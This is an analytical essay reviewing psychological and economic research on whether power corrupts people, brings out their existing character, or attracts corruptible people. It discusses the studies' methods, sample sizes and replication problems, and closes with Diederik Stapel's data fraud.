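People who felt powerful behaved as the theory predicts. People who held actual power, such as a senior post, were only slightly more inclined to approach than people without it, and they were also slightly more inhibited. This is partly because actual and felt power are only loosely correlated, at about 0.42. Wei and Jiao found that actual power makes people less inhibited to the extent that it makes them feel powerful. When they held that feeling constant, actual power made people more inhibited. The correlations they report imply a direct effect of about 0.17 on inhibition, while the direct effect on approach was close to zero.

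Their explanation is that some people don't realise they have power, so they keep behaving as if they had none. That may be true of a junior official, but it is hard to believe of many chief executives. An ordinary sense of duty could explain the result just as well. Managers have to attend to other people's problems as part of the job, and many have bosses of their own.

Wei and Jiao counted silence, withdrawal and compliance as inhibited behavior, but also helping, donating, trusting and leaders' self-sacrifice, because these put other people first. So their finding that actual power makes people more inhibited could mean that it makes them timid or that it makes them kind. The result rests on only five papers, too few to tell which, and Wei and Jiao warn that it may not be robust.

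The theory has a more general problem with classification. Sabey's business school lists helping among the bold things that powerful people do more often. Wei and Jiao count helping as inhibited, and found that powerful people did very slightly less of it. They also classed cooperation as approach and trust as inhibition, although the two usually go together. When researchers have to decide case by case whether a kind act counts as approach or inhibition, they can find support for the theory too easily.

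Wei and Jiao checked for publication bias and found little. They included unpublished theses, which helps because students have to submit a thesis whatever the results. But their statistical checks were fairly weak. One calculated how many missing studies with no effect it would take to cancel the result, which doesn't detect whether researchers measured several behaviours and reported only the one that showed an effect.

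They also found that felt power had stronger effects in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. On the index they used, China scores 80 and the United States 40, and a gap that size corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.16 in the link between felt power and approach behaviour. They suggest that powerful people in such countries face less criticism, which fits the theory's emphasis on freedom. But countries differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

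### Why "less inhibited" doesn't mean "corrupt"

Wei and Jiao split approach behaviour into a good kind, which included speaking up at work, innovating and sharing knowledge, and a bad kind, which included dishonesty, aggression, corruption and abusive leadership. Feeling or holding power correlated at least as strongly with the good kind as with the bad. The correlations were 0.18 for good and 0.11 for bad before the correction for unreliable measures, and 0.21 and 0.19 after it.

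This is evidence against the simplest version of the change view, on which power mainly makes people worse. But the two kinds of behaviour don't cancel out. A manager who offers more ideas in meetings and also harasses his assistant has made the office worse. The results also varied widely. Wei and Jiao estimate that the middle 80 percent of true correlations between power and bad behaviour run from −0.17 to 0.51. If so, in about a quarter of settings people with more power tend to behave better than people with less.

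Other studies show the same mixture. *Power and the Inattention to Obstacles and Social Constraint* reports four experiments in which power helped people express attitudes that went against social pressure, but could also lead them to disobey, which may be good or bad depending on the order. In *Power in mixed-sex stranger interactions* (2008), men and women who had power over a stranger of the opposite sex teased more freely and judged their partner's emotions less accurately. Teasing can be friendly, but it goes wrong more easily when the teaser can't tell that the other person has stopped enjoying it.

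Fradera (2016), in *New power in the hands of the chronically powerless can be toxic*, reports that priming some men with a sense of power led them to say they would be more prepared to coerce someone into sex. The priming also encouraged both men and women to believe that a subordinate desired them. These results rely on priming and on what people say they would do. Still, a boss who wrongly believes that his assistant is interested in him and feels little restraint about acting on that belief is dangerous even if he means no harm.

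*Power leads to action because it releases the psychological brakes on action*, a review of two decades of research, suggests a different mechanism, in which power gives people fewer reasons to stop rather than making them want rewards more. It makes failure seem less likely and less painful, hides other people's feelings and reduces distractions. If that is right, power will be dangerous mainly in people who already want something harmful, which is close to the character view. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* describes a related model by Hirsh and colleagues, in which a less inhibited person does whatever comes most strongly to mind, which may be a long-held wish or simply what the situation invites.

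Inhibition also doesn't always prevent wrongdoing. The theory best explains impulsive offences, such as groping, insulting someone or stealing petty cash. An embezzler who keeps false accounts for ten years needs patience, attention to threats and a good deal of self-control, as did the popes who built the Inquisition. According to approach-inhibition theory, power may make such people pursue their goals more boldly, but the theory doesn't explain how they came to have those goals.

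People with power over others are usually also less subject to those others' power, and the two conditions may have different effects. *Actor and partner power are distinct* compared people's own power in their relationships with the power their partners had over them. People with less power of their own were more inhibited. But people behaved more caringly when their partner had more power, and the same was true of employees and their bosses. Unexpectedly, people in close relationships were also less inhibited when their partner had more power. If the result about caring holds up, people are considerate partly because the other person can affect what happens to them. A ruler whom nobody can affect would lose that reason, whether or not power had made him impulsive.

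## The view that power brings out existing character

If power mostly removes people's reasons for holding back, what powerful people do will depend on what they already wanted to do. Michelle Obama made a similar point in 2012 when she said, "Being president doesn't change who you are. It reveals who you are." The Nautilus article *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017), which opens with her remark, argues that power makes jerks worse and kind people kinder.

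On this view, ordinary life makes people behave more alike than they really are. A clerk who would enjoy humiliating his colleagues usually doesn't, because they could retaliate. Another clerk would like to defend a colleague whom the boss mistreats, but keeps quiet because she needs the job. If each gets a department to run, he bullies his staff and she protects hers, though their values haven't changed.

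The character view can explain why some rulers behave decently. It also fits Wei and Jiao's findings that power is associated with good behaviour about as much as with bad, and that results vary enormously between settings. Sturm and Antonakis likewise suggest that differences between individuals may determine whether power does good or harm.

### Why outside pressure counts for less

*Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2008) explained how power brings out existing character. Power is the capacity to be uninfluenced by others as well as the capacity to influence them. Powerful people face fewer threats and give less weight to the pressures they do notice, so their own opinions, moods and goals influence them more.

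One of the five experiments tested conformity. Students did a dull task, making sentences out of jumbled words, and then rated it on a sheet that already showed ten invented ratings averaging 9.75 out of 11. Students who had just recalled having power gave it 8.68, and those who had recalled lacking power gave it 9.55. Students who saw no earlier ratings gave it 8.56, so the powerful group seems to have rated the task roughly as it would have without seeing other ratings. The comparison between the powerful and powerless groups involved 11 and 9 students, with a *p*-value of .05.

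Another experiment tested the character view more directly. Galinsky and colleagues had 72 students make nine choices about dividing points between themselves and someone else. From these choices, they classed 25 students as prosocial (trying to do well for both sides) and 35 as "proself" (putting their own outcome first). The other 12 fitted neither group. Each student then prepared to buy a pharmaceutical plant from a seller with a reputation for being either very cooperative or very competitive. Some students had first recalled a time when they had power, and others expected to manage, evaluate and reward a subordinate in a later task. A third group had no power.

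Students without power cared much less about trusting and getting on with a competitive seller (2.83 on a seven-point scale) than a cooperative one (4.20). Powerful students noticed the seller's reputation just as clearly, but it had no detectable effect on their scores, which averaged between 4.0 and 4.4. Among powerful students, those with proself values scored 0.82 lower than those with prosocial values. Values had no detectable effect among students without power.

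The result about reputation is fairly solid for a study this size (*p* = .02), but the result about values is less so. Galinsky and colleagues analysed participants with and without power separately, and an effect that is significant in one group but not in the other may still be the same size in both. Comparing the two estimates directly gives a *p*-value of about .05, and the group without power had only 19 students. The participants also didn't negotiate, so the experiment measured their intentions.

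The powerful students were also as ready to trust a notoriously competitive seller as a cooperative one, which is not obviously a good thing. The "press of the situation" includes useful warnings as well as peer pressure, and a ruler who ignores both will make more mistakes, whatever his values.

### When the office supplies the goals

Galinsky and colleagues accept that powerful people sometimes respond to their circumstances more than other people do. They argue that this happens because power makes people pursue their goals harder, and a situation can supply a goal. They cite an experiment by Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park in which people with power took their priorities from the organisation's goals more than people without power did.

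This exception seriously complicates the character view. Creighton thought that a pope's conduct owed much to the institution he acted for. If an office supplies its holder's goals, a mild man who becomes head of a persecuting church may persecute more energetically than his subordinates, and his private character would have been a poor guide to his conduct. The exception also makes the theory harder to refute, because whenever a situation sways powerful people, a defender can say afterward that it must have given them a goal.

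The last of the five experiments better fits the view that power changes people. Galinsky and colleagues told 49 students to record a speech for a policy that most students disliked, such as filling in part of a scenic lagoon on campus. None could choose a side, but students who had recalled having power felt they had had more choice (3.43 against 1.95 on a nine-point scale) and afterwards supported the policy more (4.90 against 3.00 on an eleven-point scale). Galinsky and colleagues attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having freely said something one doesn't believe, which people often relieve by starting to believe it.

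A minister who signs a harsh order because his officials put it in front of him might go through the same process. He feels the decision was his, so he comes to think it was right. Holding power would then have given him a new conviction, which is not what the character view predicts.

### Moral identity and the points game

The best-known evidence for the character view is *Does power corrupt or enable?* by DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012). They measured moral identity, which is how important traits such as being caring, fair and generous are to someone's sense of self. They predicted that feeling powerful would make people with a weak moral identity more selfish and people with a strong one less selfish.

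Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes the two studies. In the experiment, 102 undergraduates shared a pool of 500 points with other people, and each could take up to ten. Taking more points improved their chance of winning $100, but if people took too many, the pool would run out and nobody would win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, regardless of their moral identity. Of those who had written about having power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

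Those last two figures average 6.5, the same as for students who had not thought about power, so the two changes cancelled out.

The other study surveyed 173 working adults. More assertive participants were more likely to admit having cheated their employer in the past week if they had a weak moral identity, and less likely if they had a strong one. Assertiveness is very different from holding power, and some people who cheat their employers don't admit it in surveys.

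DeCelles and colleagues attribute both results to moral awareness. Power made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the ethics of what they were doing, and people with a weak one less alert. This goes further than Galinsky's mechanism, in which power only stops other people's opinions from influencing them.

Two other sets of experiments found similar patterns. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh compared "communal" people, who see themselves as helpful and sensitive to others' needs, with "exchange" people, who track what they give and receive in relationships. In one of their experiments, published in 2001, participants divided tasks between themselves and a partner. According to Nautilus, thinking about power led exchange people to give the partner more of the work and communal people to take on more themselves. Galinsky and colleagues add that the two types did not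 differ when they lacked power.

Stéphane Côté and colleagues (2011) studied empathic accuracy, the ability to judge correctly what someone else is feeling. In three studies, the link between concern for others and accuracy was stronger among people with more power. One study found this pattern among employees. In another, the researchers put some people in a considerate frame of mind, which helped them read a stranger's emotions only if they also felt powerful. So power may amplify a passing mood as well as settled character. If it does, a ruler's conduct will depend partly on his recent interactions with other people.

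### Which traits matter

Melissa Williams, a psychologist at Emory University, reviewed this research in the *Journal of Management* in 2014. She sorted the traits that lead people to use power well or badly into four groups: personality, individualism, values and the desire for power. Nautilus illustrates each group with studies, including these four.

| Group of traits | Who took part | Finding | Comparison with people without power |
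|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 76 prisoners convicted of high-level white-collar crime and 150 managers | The prisoners were more narcissistic | None |
| Individualism | 53 senior managers | Those who most wanted to stand out behaved more abusively | None |
| Values | Dutch students sharing 400 tokens in groups of four | Competitive and individualistic students took more when they were leaders; cooperative ones did not | Followers |
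| Desire for power | Female students playing managers | Those who thought some groups should dominate others were likelier to move pollution abroad than fix it | None |

The last column matters because the character view claims that power makes traits affect behavior more. Studies that include only people with power can show that bosses who behave badly have unpleasant traits, but those people might behave just as badly without power. Only the study of Dutch students compares the same traits with and without power. A field study by Barbara Wisse and Ed Sleebos makes a similar comparison among 225 managers, measuring Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends. Machiavellianism was more strongly associated with abusive supervision among managers who saw their positions as powerful.

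Williams's own research complicates her list. In a 2017 study, men who felt entitled to power became more hostile towards women when they got some, while men who were content with the influence they had became less hostile after a momentary boost. The effect of power varied with whether a man felt deprived of it, which depends on his circumstances as well as his character.

Culture can also make a difference. Nautilus reports that thinking about power brought entitlement to mind for European Americans and responsibility for Asian Americans. If that is right, the values that power brings out are partly those a society has taught people to associate with it.

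### Small samples and many traits

All these studies look for an interaction, meaning that the effect of power depends on a trait. Interactions often need much larger samples than simple effects. Detecting a simple effect of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 200 people. That sample would still be enough if power made the selfish half worse by 0.4 and the decent half better by the same amount. But if power made the selfish half worse by 0.4 and left the others unchanged, the study would need about 800 people.

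With 102 students, DeCelles and colleagues could reliably detect a full reversal only if power moved students above and below average in moral identity in opposite directions, each by more than half a standard deviation. The finding that power improves decent people depends on only about a quarter of the sample, the students who would have been both powerful and above average in moral identity. Galinsky and colleagues had only 72 students across three power conditions.

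None of these experiments seems to have had a large, preregistered replication. Several teams have found the same general pattern, which is somewhat reassuring, but they used different traits each time. A researcher who finds that power has no average effect can test moral identity, then narcissism, then guilt, until one appears to change the effect of power. With this many traits to choose from, chance alone would produce a fair number of publishable interactions. Most of the experiments also relied on power priming.

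Another problem with moral identity is that people rate their own. Someone who calls compassion central to who he is may only like to think so. In *Moral Character in the Workplace*, adults' answers to surveys about their own character predicted what they did months later, which is some reason to trust self-ratings. In the points game, however, moral identity made no difference among students who had not thought about power. A defender of the character view would say that social pressure was hiding their real values, but it is hard to see what pressure would stop a generous student from taking four points instead of six, except perhaps the fear that everyone else would take ten.

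### What power does to a decent person

Both the change view and the character view expect power to make a selfish person behave worse, so the test is whether it makes decent people behave worse too. So far the experiments favour the character view. Students with a strong moral identity took fewer points when they felt powerful, communal people took on more work, and cooperative leaders in the Dutch study took no more than cooperative followers. The samples are small, but a strong and general corrupting effect should have made at least one of these groups behave worse.

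These experiments mostly measured generosity with points or chores, but a decent person can do harm in other ways. *Power, Moral Clarity and Punishment in the Workplace* argues that feeling powerful makes people surer about what is right and wrong, and therefore harsher towards those who break the rules. Acton's popes would easily have passed a test of moral identity. If power made an inquisitor more certain of his principles, he would have burned more heretics, though he might still have behaved generously in these experiments.

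*New Insights into Corruption* (Rock, 2013), a doctoral dissertation, proposes another way that decent people might come to behave badly. Approach-inhibition theory holds that power shifts people's attention from threats to rewards. Rock suggests that this shift extends to morality, so that powerful people focus on the good they do and intend, and play down their transgressions. A leader who cares deeply about feeding the poor might then excuse himself for jailing a few journalists. In three studies, Rock found evidence for this that she calls only "suggestive". She found none for the related idea that power makes people feel moral and that they treat this feeling as permission to misbehave.

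Moral identity may not be fixed either. Aquino, Lim and colleagues (2009) argue that situations can make it more or less prominent in someone's mind, and tested this with tasks such as recalling the Ten Commandments. High office is full of such situations. A president might hear every day that he is indispensable and seldom hear from anyone he has harmed. Having students think about power for a few minutes cannot show whether a strong moral identity would last through ten years of that.

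## The view that corruptible people seek and win power

A ruler who abuses his office may have been abusive long before he held it. On the selection view, we need to explain how he came to power. Most laboratory experiments, including the moral identity studies, can't help with this because they give power to students who never asked for it.

The best argument for this view starts from the fact that powerful posts are hard to win. Almost everyone who becomes a party leader or a general has wanted the post for years and beaten others who wanted it too. Someone who hopes to profit from office, or who enjoys ordering people about, has a reason to try that a decent person lacks. A candidate willing to lie about a rival can also use a tactic that a more scrupulous one won't. Each advantage could be slight and still add up over a long career. Corruptible people could then be overrepresented among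 the powerful even if power changed nobody.

Some people who studied atrocities came to a similar conclusion. Carnahan and McFarland's *Let's Go Directly to Jail!* cites the psychologist Ervin Staub, who observed in 1989 that young men disposed to cruelty often chose to join groups such as the Nazi SS. It also quotes Henry Nelson, an Air Force psychiatrist who assessed the abuse at Abu Ghraib for the American military. Nelson thought prison work and interrogation might attract "inadequate and immoral men and women desiring dominance", and pointed to two of the abusers, who had been prison guards before the war.

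This view holds that corruptible people are more likely to want power and more likely to get it. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, someone may want power but never persuade anyone to grant it.

### Who wants to work for the government

Students are unlikely to answer honestly if asked whether they would take bribes in a government job, so economists have used dice to measure dishonesty. In the original version, by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, each Swiss student rolled a die in private and was paid according to the number they reported. Nobody could tell whether a particular student lied, but in an honest group about one in six would report the best-paying number, and 35 percent of the students did. If every liar claimed that number, about 22 percent of the group were willing to lie, including those who rolled it and didn't need to.

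Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, adapted the task to compare individuals. They had 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, roll a die 42 times and paid them more for higher numbers. An honest student would typically report about 147 points, and only one in a hundred would reach 173 by luck. About a third of the students, well over two hundred, reported at least that many, compared with the seven or so expected in an honest group of that size.

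Students in the top half of reported points were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job than those in the bottom half, though this difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. The evidence is stronger across the full range of scores, where each additional standard deviation was associated with a 4.2 percentage point increase, significant at the 1 percent level. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to prefer government jobs.

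To test whether cheating at dice was related to corruption at work, Hanna and Wang also gave the task to 165 government nurses. The nurses played for sweets because the researchers could not pay government workers in cash. Researchers had already made surprise visits to the nurses' clinics over more than two years. Nurses with above-average scores were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent on days they were paid to work. A nurse's score did not predict whether the doctor at the same clinic turned up, so badly run clinics are less likely to explain the link.

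Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, ran a similar study in Denmark with 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen, and found the opposite. Each student played forty rounds. In each round, they thought of a number, watched a die roll on a screen, and then reported their guess, earning two kroner (about 33 cents) if it was correct. An honest student would be right about seven times. Barfort and colleagues estimated how often each student cheated by taking the share of correct guesses beyond one in six and multiplying by 6/5, so a student who claimed 20 correct guesses had probably cheated in about 40 percent of the rounds.

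Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. The gap is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it appeared with every measure of job preference that the researchers tried. Students of the three subjects are also more likely than most to reach positions of power. At the time, people with degrees in those subjects held all the deputy secretary posts in Denmark and about 40 percent of the seats in parliament.

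The Danish students who cheated more also cared more about pay, and the Danish government pays less than private employers. When students chose between jobs at different hypothetical salaries, more of the dishonest ones chose the public sector as its pay rose. The American Economic Association's *You can't buy honesty* (2019) therefore suggests that low public pay may partly explain why Danish officials are honest.

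Low pay might have a different effect in India, where officials can more easily add to their salaries by taking bribes. Hanna and Wang's model assumes that dishonest people have more to gain from government work than from private work. If that is true in India and false in Denmark, both results make sense. Greedy people go where they can make the most money, and whether that is government depends on what officials can get away with. A corrupt civil service would then attract people who keep it corrupt, while an honest one would put them off. Cutting officials' pay in a corrupt country could make corruption worse by driving out those unwilling to take bribes.

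Two countries are too few to establish this. The Indian students were mostly studying commerce at mid-ranking universities, and the Danes were at an elite one. A smaller Indian study by Banerjee and colleagues supported Hanna and Wang's finding, but a study of 60 Indonesian students found no link between bribery in a game and job preferences. All these studies measured the jobs students wanted rather than the ones they got, and a government job may bring very little power over others.

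Recruiting for honesty could still help if employers could measure it. Hanna and Wang found that choosing applicants for ability, as India's civil service exams do, would not change the average honesty of those hired. Nurses' answers to direct questions about bribery did not predict which of them would skip work. A dishonest candidate can give the approved answer to an ethics question, and the dice task would probably stop working too once candidates knew that a high score would rule them out.

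### Who answers an advertisement for a prison

The Stanford prison experiment is probably the most famous evidence that power corrupts ordinary people. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo advertised for male students to join "a psychological study of prison life" at $15 a day. Of the 75 who responded, he and his colleagues chose the 24 they judged most stable and mature, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a Stanford basement. By Zimbardo's account, guards stripped and hooded prisoners, denied them food and bedding, and made them clean toilets with their bare hands. He had planned to run the experiment for up to two weeks but stopped it after six days.

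Zimbardo concluded that a bad enough situation can lead good people to do evil. He assigned the roles at random, so differences in character are unlikely to explain why the guards behaved so differently from the prisoners. But all of the men had chosen to answer an advertisement about prison life.

In *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland tested whether the wording of the original advertisement affected who volunteered. They placed almost the same advertisement in university newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, raising the pay to $70 to allow for inflation. Some of the newspapers printed a version without the words "of prison life". Compared with the men who answered that version, those who applied for the prison study scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and the belief that some groups should dominate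 others, and lower on empathy and altruism.

So three words in an advertisement attracted a different kind of volunteer. The sample was fairly small, because Carnahan and McFarland stopped recruiting once they had at least 30 applicants for each version. They never ran a mock prison, so nobody knows whether these men would have behaved worse in one. They also admit that they can't tell who answered the advertisement in 1971. Zimbardo's team gave their participants personality tests, which mostly failed to predict their behavior, but with so few guards the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

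Carnahan and McFarland suggested that similar people may have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse", according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. An aggressive guard may hold back when gentle colleagues disapprove, but he has less reason to among other aggressive guards. If so, a job that attracts slightly more aggressive people could end up with a much more abusive staff.

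Zimbardo's team told the guards how to behave, which is a more serious problem for his conclusion. The French historian of science Thibault Le Texier set out the evidence in a 2018 book and a 2019 article in *American Psychologist*. *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed* (Perry, 2025) reports that the book documents how the researchers coached the guards to dehumanise the prisoners. Prison Legal News quotes a recording in which David Jaffe, the student who acted as warden, tells a guard that "every guard is going to be what we call a 'tough guard'".

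Even with coaching, the guards did not all behave alike. The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman notes in Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* that some were cruel, some offered to run errands for the prisoners, and some were kind to them. He also describes a later BBC prison study, overseen by an ethics committee, in which the guards were uneasy about their role and the prisoners overthrew them. The BBC researchers also told prisoners at the start that they might become guards, so the two studies differed in more than the coaching.

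The Stanford experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether power corrupts. The researchers had no comparison group of guards whom they left alone, so nobody can separate the effect of having power from the effect of being told to use it harshly. According to a post by the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning, the guards saw themselves as the experimenters' assistants, and the study shows how strongly a researcher's expectations can affect people. That seems right, and it has some bearing on real institutions, where many people who abuse power have someone above them asking for toughness. The experiment suggests that many people in that position will comply and some will refuse.

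### Who rises at work

People who want power do not always get it, and the evidence on who gets it is less favourable to the selection view. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) followed two groups, of 457 and 214 people, who had taken personality tests as students at American universities, before their careers began. About 14 years later, the researchers measured their power at work, meaning their influence, their rank and, in the larger group, their control over subordinates. In the smaller group, coworkers also rated their power.

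In both groups, students one standard deviation above average in extraversion ended up about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in power. Students who were more disagreeable, which in this test means quarrelsome, cold and selfish, gained no detectable advantage (0.045 and 0.02 standard deviations). Moderately disagreeable students gained none either, and neither did disagreeable students who worked in combative workplaces.

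The ratings in the smaller group suggest a reason. People who intimidated others had somewhat more power, but so did people who were generous and helpful. Disagreeable people intimidated others more and helped less, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In two studies, Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people gained power as often as agreeable ones. Ethical Systems' *Are Jerks More Likely to Have Workplace Power?* calls this result encouraging, but it is only half encouraging, because it means that organisations were failing to keep disagreeable people out. The researchers preregistered both studies and measured personality before anyone had power, so this is much better evidence than a comparison of managers with their staff.

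The study could still have missed an advantage that matters at the very top. In the larger group, the data are compatible with a true effect as big as 0.14. An effect that size would be tiny for an ordinary career, but if it held all the way up, the most powerful one percent would be more than a third of a standard deviation more disagreeable than average. The participants were mostly in their late thirties, and probably few of them ran anything large. According to Medical Xpress (2020), Anderson warned that the findings don't directly apply to elections, though he expected politicians to need allies as well.

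Being disagreeable is also different from being corruptible. A charming embezzler might describe himself as warm and cooperative, and his coworkers might agree. Ethical Systems quotes Stanford management professor Charles O'Reilly as saying that narcissists do well in interviews and can fake good performance by taking credit for other people's work. The study can rule out much of an advantage for openly selfish and combative people, but it is weaker evidence about people who hide those traits.

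Anderson and colleagues suggest that if nastiness doesn't help people get power, the nasty behaviour of powerful people may come from having power. Their data don't support this very well, because when they measured personality again at the end of the study, they still found no link between disagreeableness and power. If 14 years of rising through an organisation had made people selfish and combative, the powerful ones should have been more disagreeable than the rest. But people may not notice such a change in themselves, or may not admit it on a questionnaire.

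### Leaders who want power

Even if the people who most want power do get it, that is a problem only if they use it worse than others would. The best recent evidence on whether they do is *Implicit motives and conflict intensity* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Political Psychology* of 24 studies with a total sample of 1,258. The studies compared documents from periods of severe conflict, such as the approach to a war, with documents from milder disputes, and measured how much of the language expressed a wish for power.

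Documents from severe conflicts contained more power language, with an effect size of *g* = 0.55. This means that a randomly chosen document from a severe conflict would contain more power language than one from a less severe conflict about 65% of the time. The result held up when the researchers checked for publication bias and unusually influential samples. They also expected language expressing a wish for friendly relations to be rarer in severe conflicts, but the difference was small (−0.19) and could easily have been chance.

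This fits the idea that power-hungry leaders are dangerous but doesn't establish it. Even a peaceful prime minister will talk about strength and control when the country faces invasion, so the conflict may produce the language. The analysis compares situations rather than leaders. A fair test would measure leaders' motives before they took office and then see how often they went to war. The analysis also doesn't test whether people who want power are more likely to win it.

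### How selection can look like corruption

Selection could make the powerful look corrupted even if power never changed anyone. Suppose that one person in ten would take a bribe, and that nothing changes this. A town of 1,000 adults would have 100 corruptible people. If a fifth of them apply for official posts, and a tenth of everyone else does, there will be 20 corruptible applicants and 90 honest ones. Corruptible people will make up 18 percent of the applicants, compared with 10 percent of the town.

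If 18 percent of applicants are corruptible and the people who hire officials can't tell which ones, 18 percent of officials will be corruptible too. We would expect roughly this if the findings of the Indian dice study and Anderson's career study both held, because dishonest people would be keener to apply but no better at getting promoted. If corruptible officials were also one and a half times as likely as others to win each promotion, they would make up about 43 percent of those at the top after three promotions.

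None of these officials had taken a bribe before, because they had no power that anyone would pay them to use. Office gave them only the opportunity. An observer who followed them into office would see people with clean records start to take bribes, and would find more bribery among senior officials than junior ones, as Acton's claim that more power brings more corruption would predict. But he would be wrong to conclude from either pattern that power had corrupted them.

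Data from real officials can be just as ambiguous. Among Hanna and Wang's nurses, those who had worked longer for the government had higher dice scores. Government service may have made them less honest, the honest ones may have left, or the government may have recruited differently in the past. But nurses who had stayed longer at the same clinic had lower scores. Hanna and Wang suggest that dishonest nurses may be better at getting transferred to better posts, which would be a small example of corruptible people getting the positions they want.

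Hanna and Wang's study could help to separate these explanations, because the researchers collected the students' contact details so that they could find out years later which jobs they got. Repeating the dice task with those who became officials and those who didn't would show whether holding office had changed the officials.

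## Whether feeling powerful changes behaviour: the replication record

Following officials through their careers takes years, so many psychologists instead ask students to remember having power and then see what they do. Many of the experiments behind both the change view and the character view work this way, including the points game in which DeCelles and colleagues found that moral identity mattered. Sceptics say that such results often disappear in larger replications, and that researchers have misread many of the results that remain.

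For the method to work, remembering having power has to make people feel powerful, and that feeling has to change what they do. A replication can fail at either step, but only a failure at the second, where people feel powerful and still behave as usual, is evidence against the theory. If people never feel powerful, the experiment hasn't tested whether the feeling changes behaviour.

### Blackjack, a fan and a common pool

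Galinsky et al. thought that power makes people act, whether the action does good or harm. They tested this in three experiments and used the recall task only in the last two.

In the first experiment, researchers told 32 students and university staff that a leadership questionnaire had picked the managers for a Lego-building task, but they chose the managers at random. Each manager would direct the builders, evaluate them in private and decide how to divide a $15 bonus. Before the building began, each participant played a hand of blackjack on a computer. They held 16 against a dealer's ten, where taking a card improves the odds, although most professional players don't take one. Twelve of the 13 managers took a card, compared with 11 of the 19 builders (*p* = .04). If one more manager had declined, the *p*-value would have risen to about .11.

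In the second experiment, 66 students described either "a particular incident in which you had power over another individual or individuals" or an incident in which someone had power over them. Each student then sat at a desk with a fan blowing in their face, without being told whether they could touch it. Of the students who had recalled having power, 18 of 26 moved the fan or switched it off, compared with 14 of 33 who had recalled lacking it. But the high-power group had also just divided some lottery tickets for a $300 dinner between themselves and another student. This gave them a small amount of actual control, so the memory may not explain the whole difference.

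The third experiment, with 155 business students, used only the recall task and added a neutral group, who described what they had done the day before. Some students could take up to ten points a round from a common pool, and others could give up to ten points to one. Students who had recalled having power took or gave 6.31 points on average, against 5.39 for the neutral group and 5.06 for those who had recalled lacking power. The gap between the powerful and neutral groups is a little under 0.4 standard deviations.

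Galinsky et al. concluded that power leads to action "regardless of whether that action had prosocial or antisocial consequences". When the results are separated, students who recalled having power gave clearly more than the neutral group (5.38 points against 4.14). They also took more (7.20 against 6.70), but that difference could easily have been chance. The experiment that introduced the recall task therefore provided good evidence that power made people more generous and only a hint that it made them greedier. The difference between power's effects on giving and taking wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that power improves people.

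Galinsky et al. also tested whether students who remembered having power acted more only because they had written about more energetic events, which put them in an energetic mood. A coder scored the essays about having or lacking power for how much power and how much action they described. Students whose essays described more power acted more, but those whose essays described more action did not. Galinsky et al. could not rule out that students were copying how they imagined a powerful person would behave. Sturm and Antonakis later made this possibility one of their main criticisms of the method.

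### Stricter with others, easier on themselves

The experiments that come closest to showing corruption are about hypocrisy. In *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) reported five experiments with 338 Dutch students in all, and argued that power makes people demand more of others while allowing themselves more.

In the first study, 61 students recalled having or lacking power. Half of them then judged how acceptable it is to exaggerate travel expenses. The other half rolled dice in private to decide how many lottery tickets they would get, so they could cheat undetected. In the dice group, students who had recalled having power claimed more tickets (*p* = .04). In the other group, those who had recalled having power judged exaggerating expenses more harshly, though that result was weaker (*p* = .08).

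In the next three experiments, students rated how acceptable an offence was on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (fully acceptable). Some rated committing it themselves, and others rated someone else committing it.

| Offence | How students got a sense of power | Powerful: own offence / others' | Powerless: own offence / others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding when late | Playing a prime minister or a civil servant | 7.63 / 6.33 | 7.23 / 7.33 |
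| Leaving extra wages off a tax return | Recall task | 7.57 / 6.63 | 6.84 / 7.70 |
| Keeping a stolen bicycle | Word puzzle | 4.43 / 2.93 | 3.16 / 4.70 |

The powerful students excused themselves more readily than they excused others. Students without power showed no sign of this, and in the tax and bicycle experiments they were significantly harder on themselves than on other people, a pattern Lammers and colleagues called "hypercrisy".

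The last experiment tested whether the effect depends on feeling entitled to power. Students who recalled power they thought they deserved rated keeping the bicycle at 6.90 for themselves and 5.09 for others. The pattern reversed for students who recalled power they thought they didn't deserve, at 3.87 and 6.00. Lammers and colleagues inferred that hypocrisy comes from a sense of entitlement, and that people can curb it by exposing illegitimate power. In the biscuit experiment in *Legitimacy Crisis?*, by contrast, the powerful took more when nobody had given a reason for their power.

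These results are weaker than they look in the table. The speeding and bicycle experiments had 42 students each, or about ten per group. For the central claim, that powerful people go easier on themselves, the four *p*-values were .02, .03, .06 and .06. No student judged both themselves and others, so the experiments compared groups and could not show that any one person held a double standard. Only the dice game measured behaviour. No experiment had a neutral group, so part of the effect that Lammers and colleagues attributed to power may come from powerless students being harder on themselves.

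### Diederik Stapel

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, was the middle author on the hypocrisy paper. In 2011 junior colleagues reported him for fraud, and Tilburg University suspended him. He admitted inventing data. In 2012 the joint final report by committees at the three Dutch universities where he had worked found fraud in 55 of his papers. He had often planned an experiment with a colleague or student, said he would arrange the data collection himself, and then handed over numbers he had made up. His co-authors usually didn't know.

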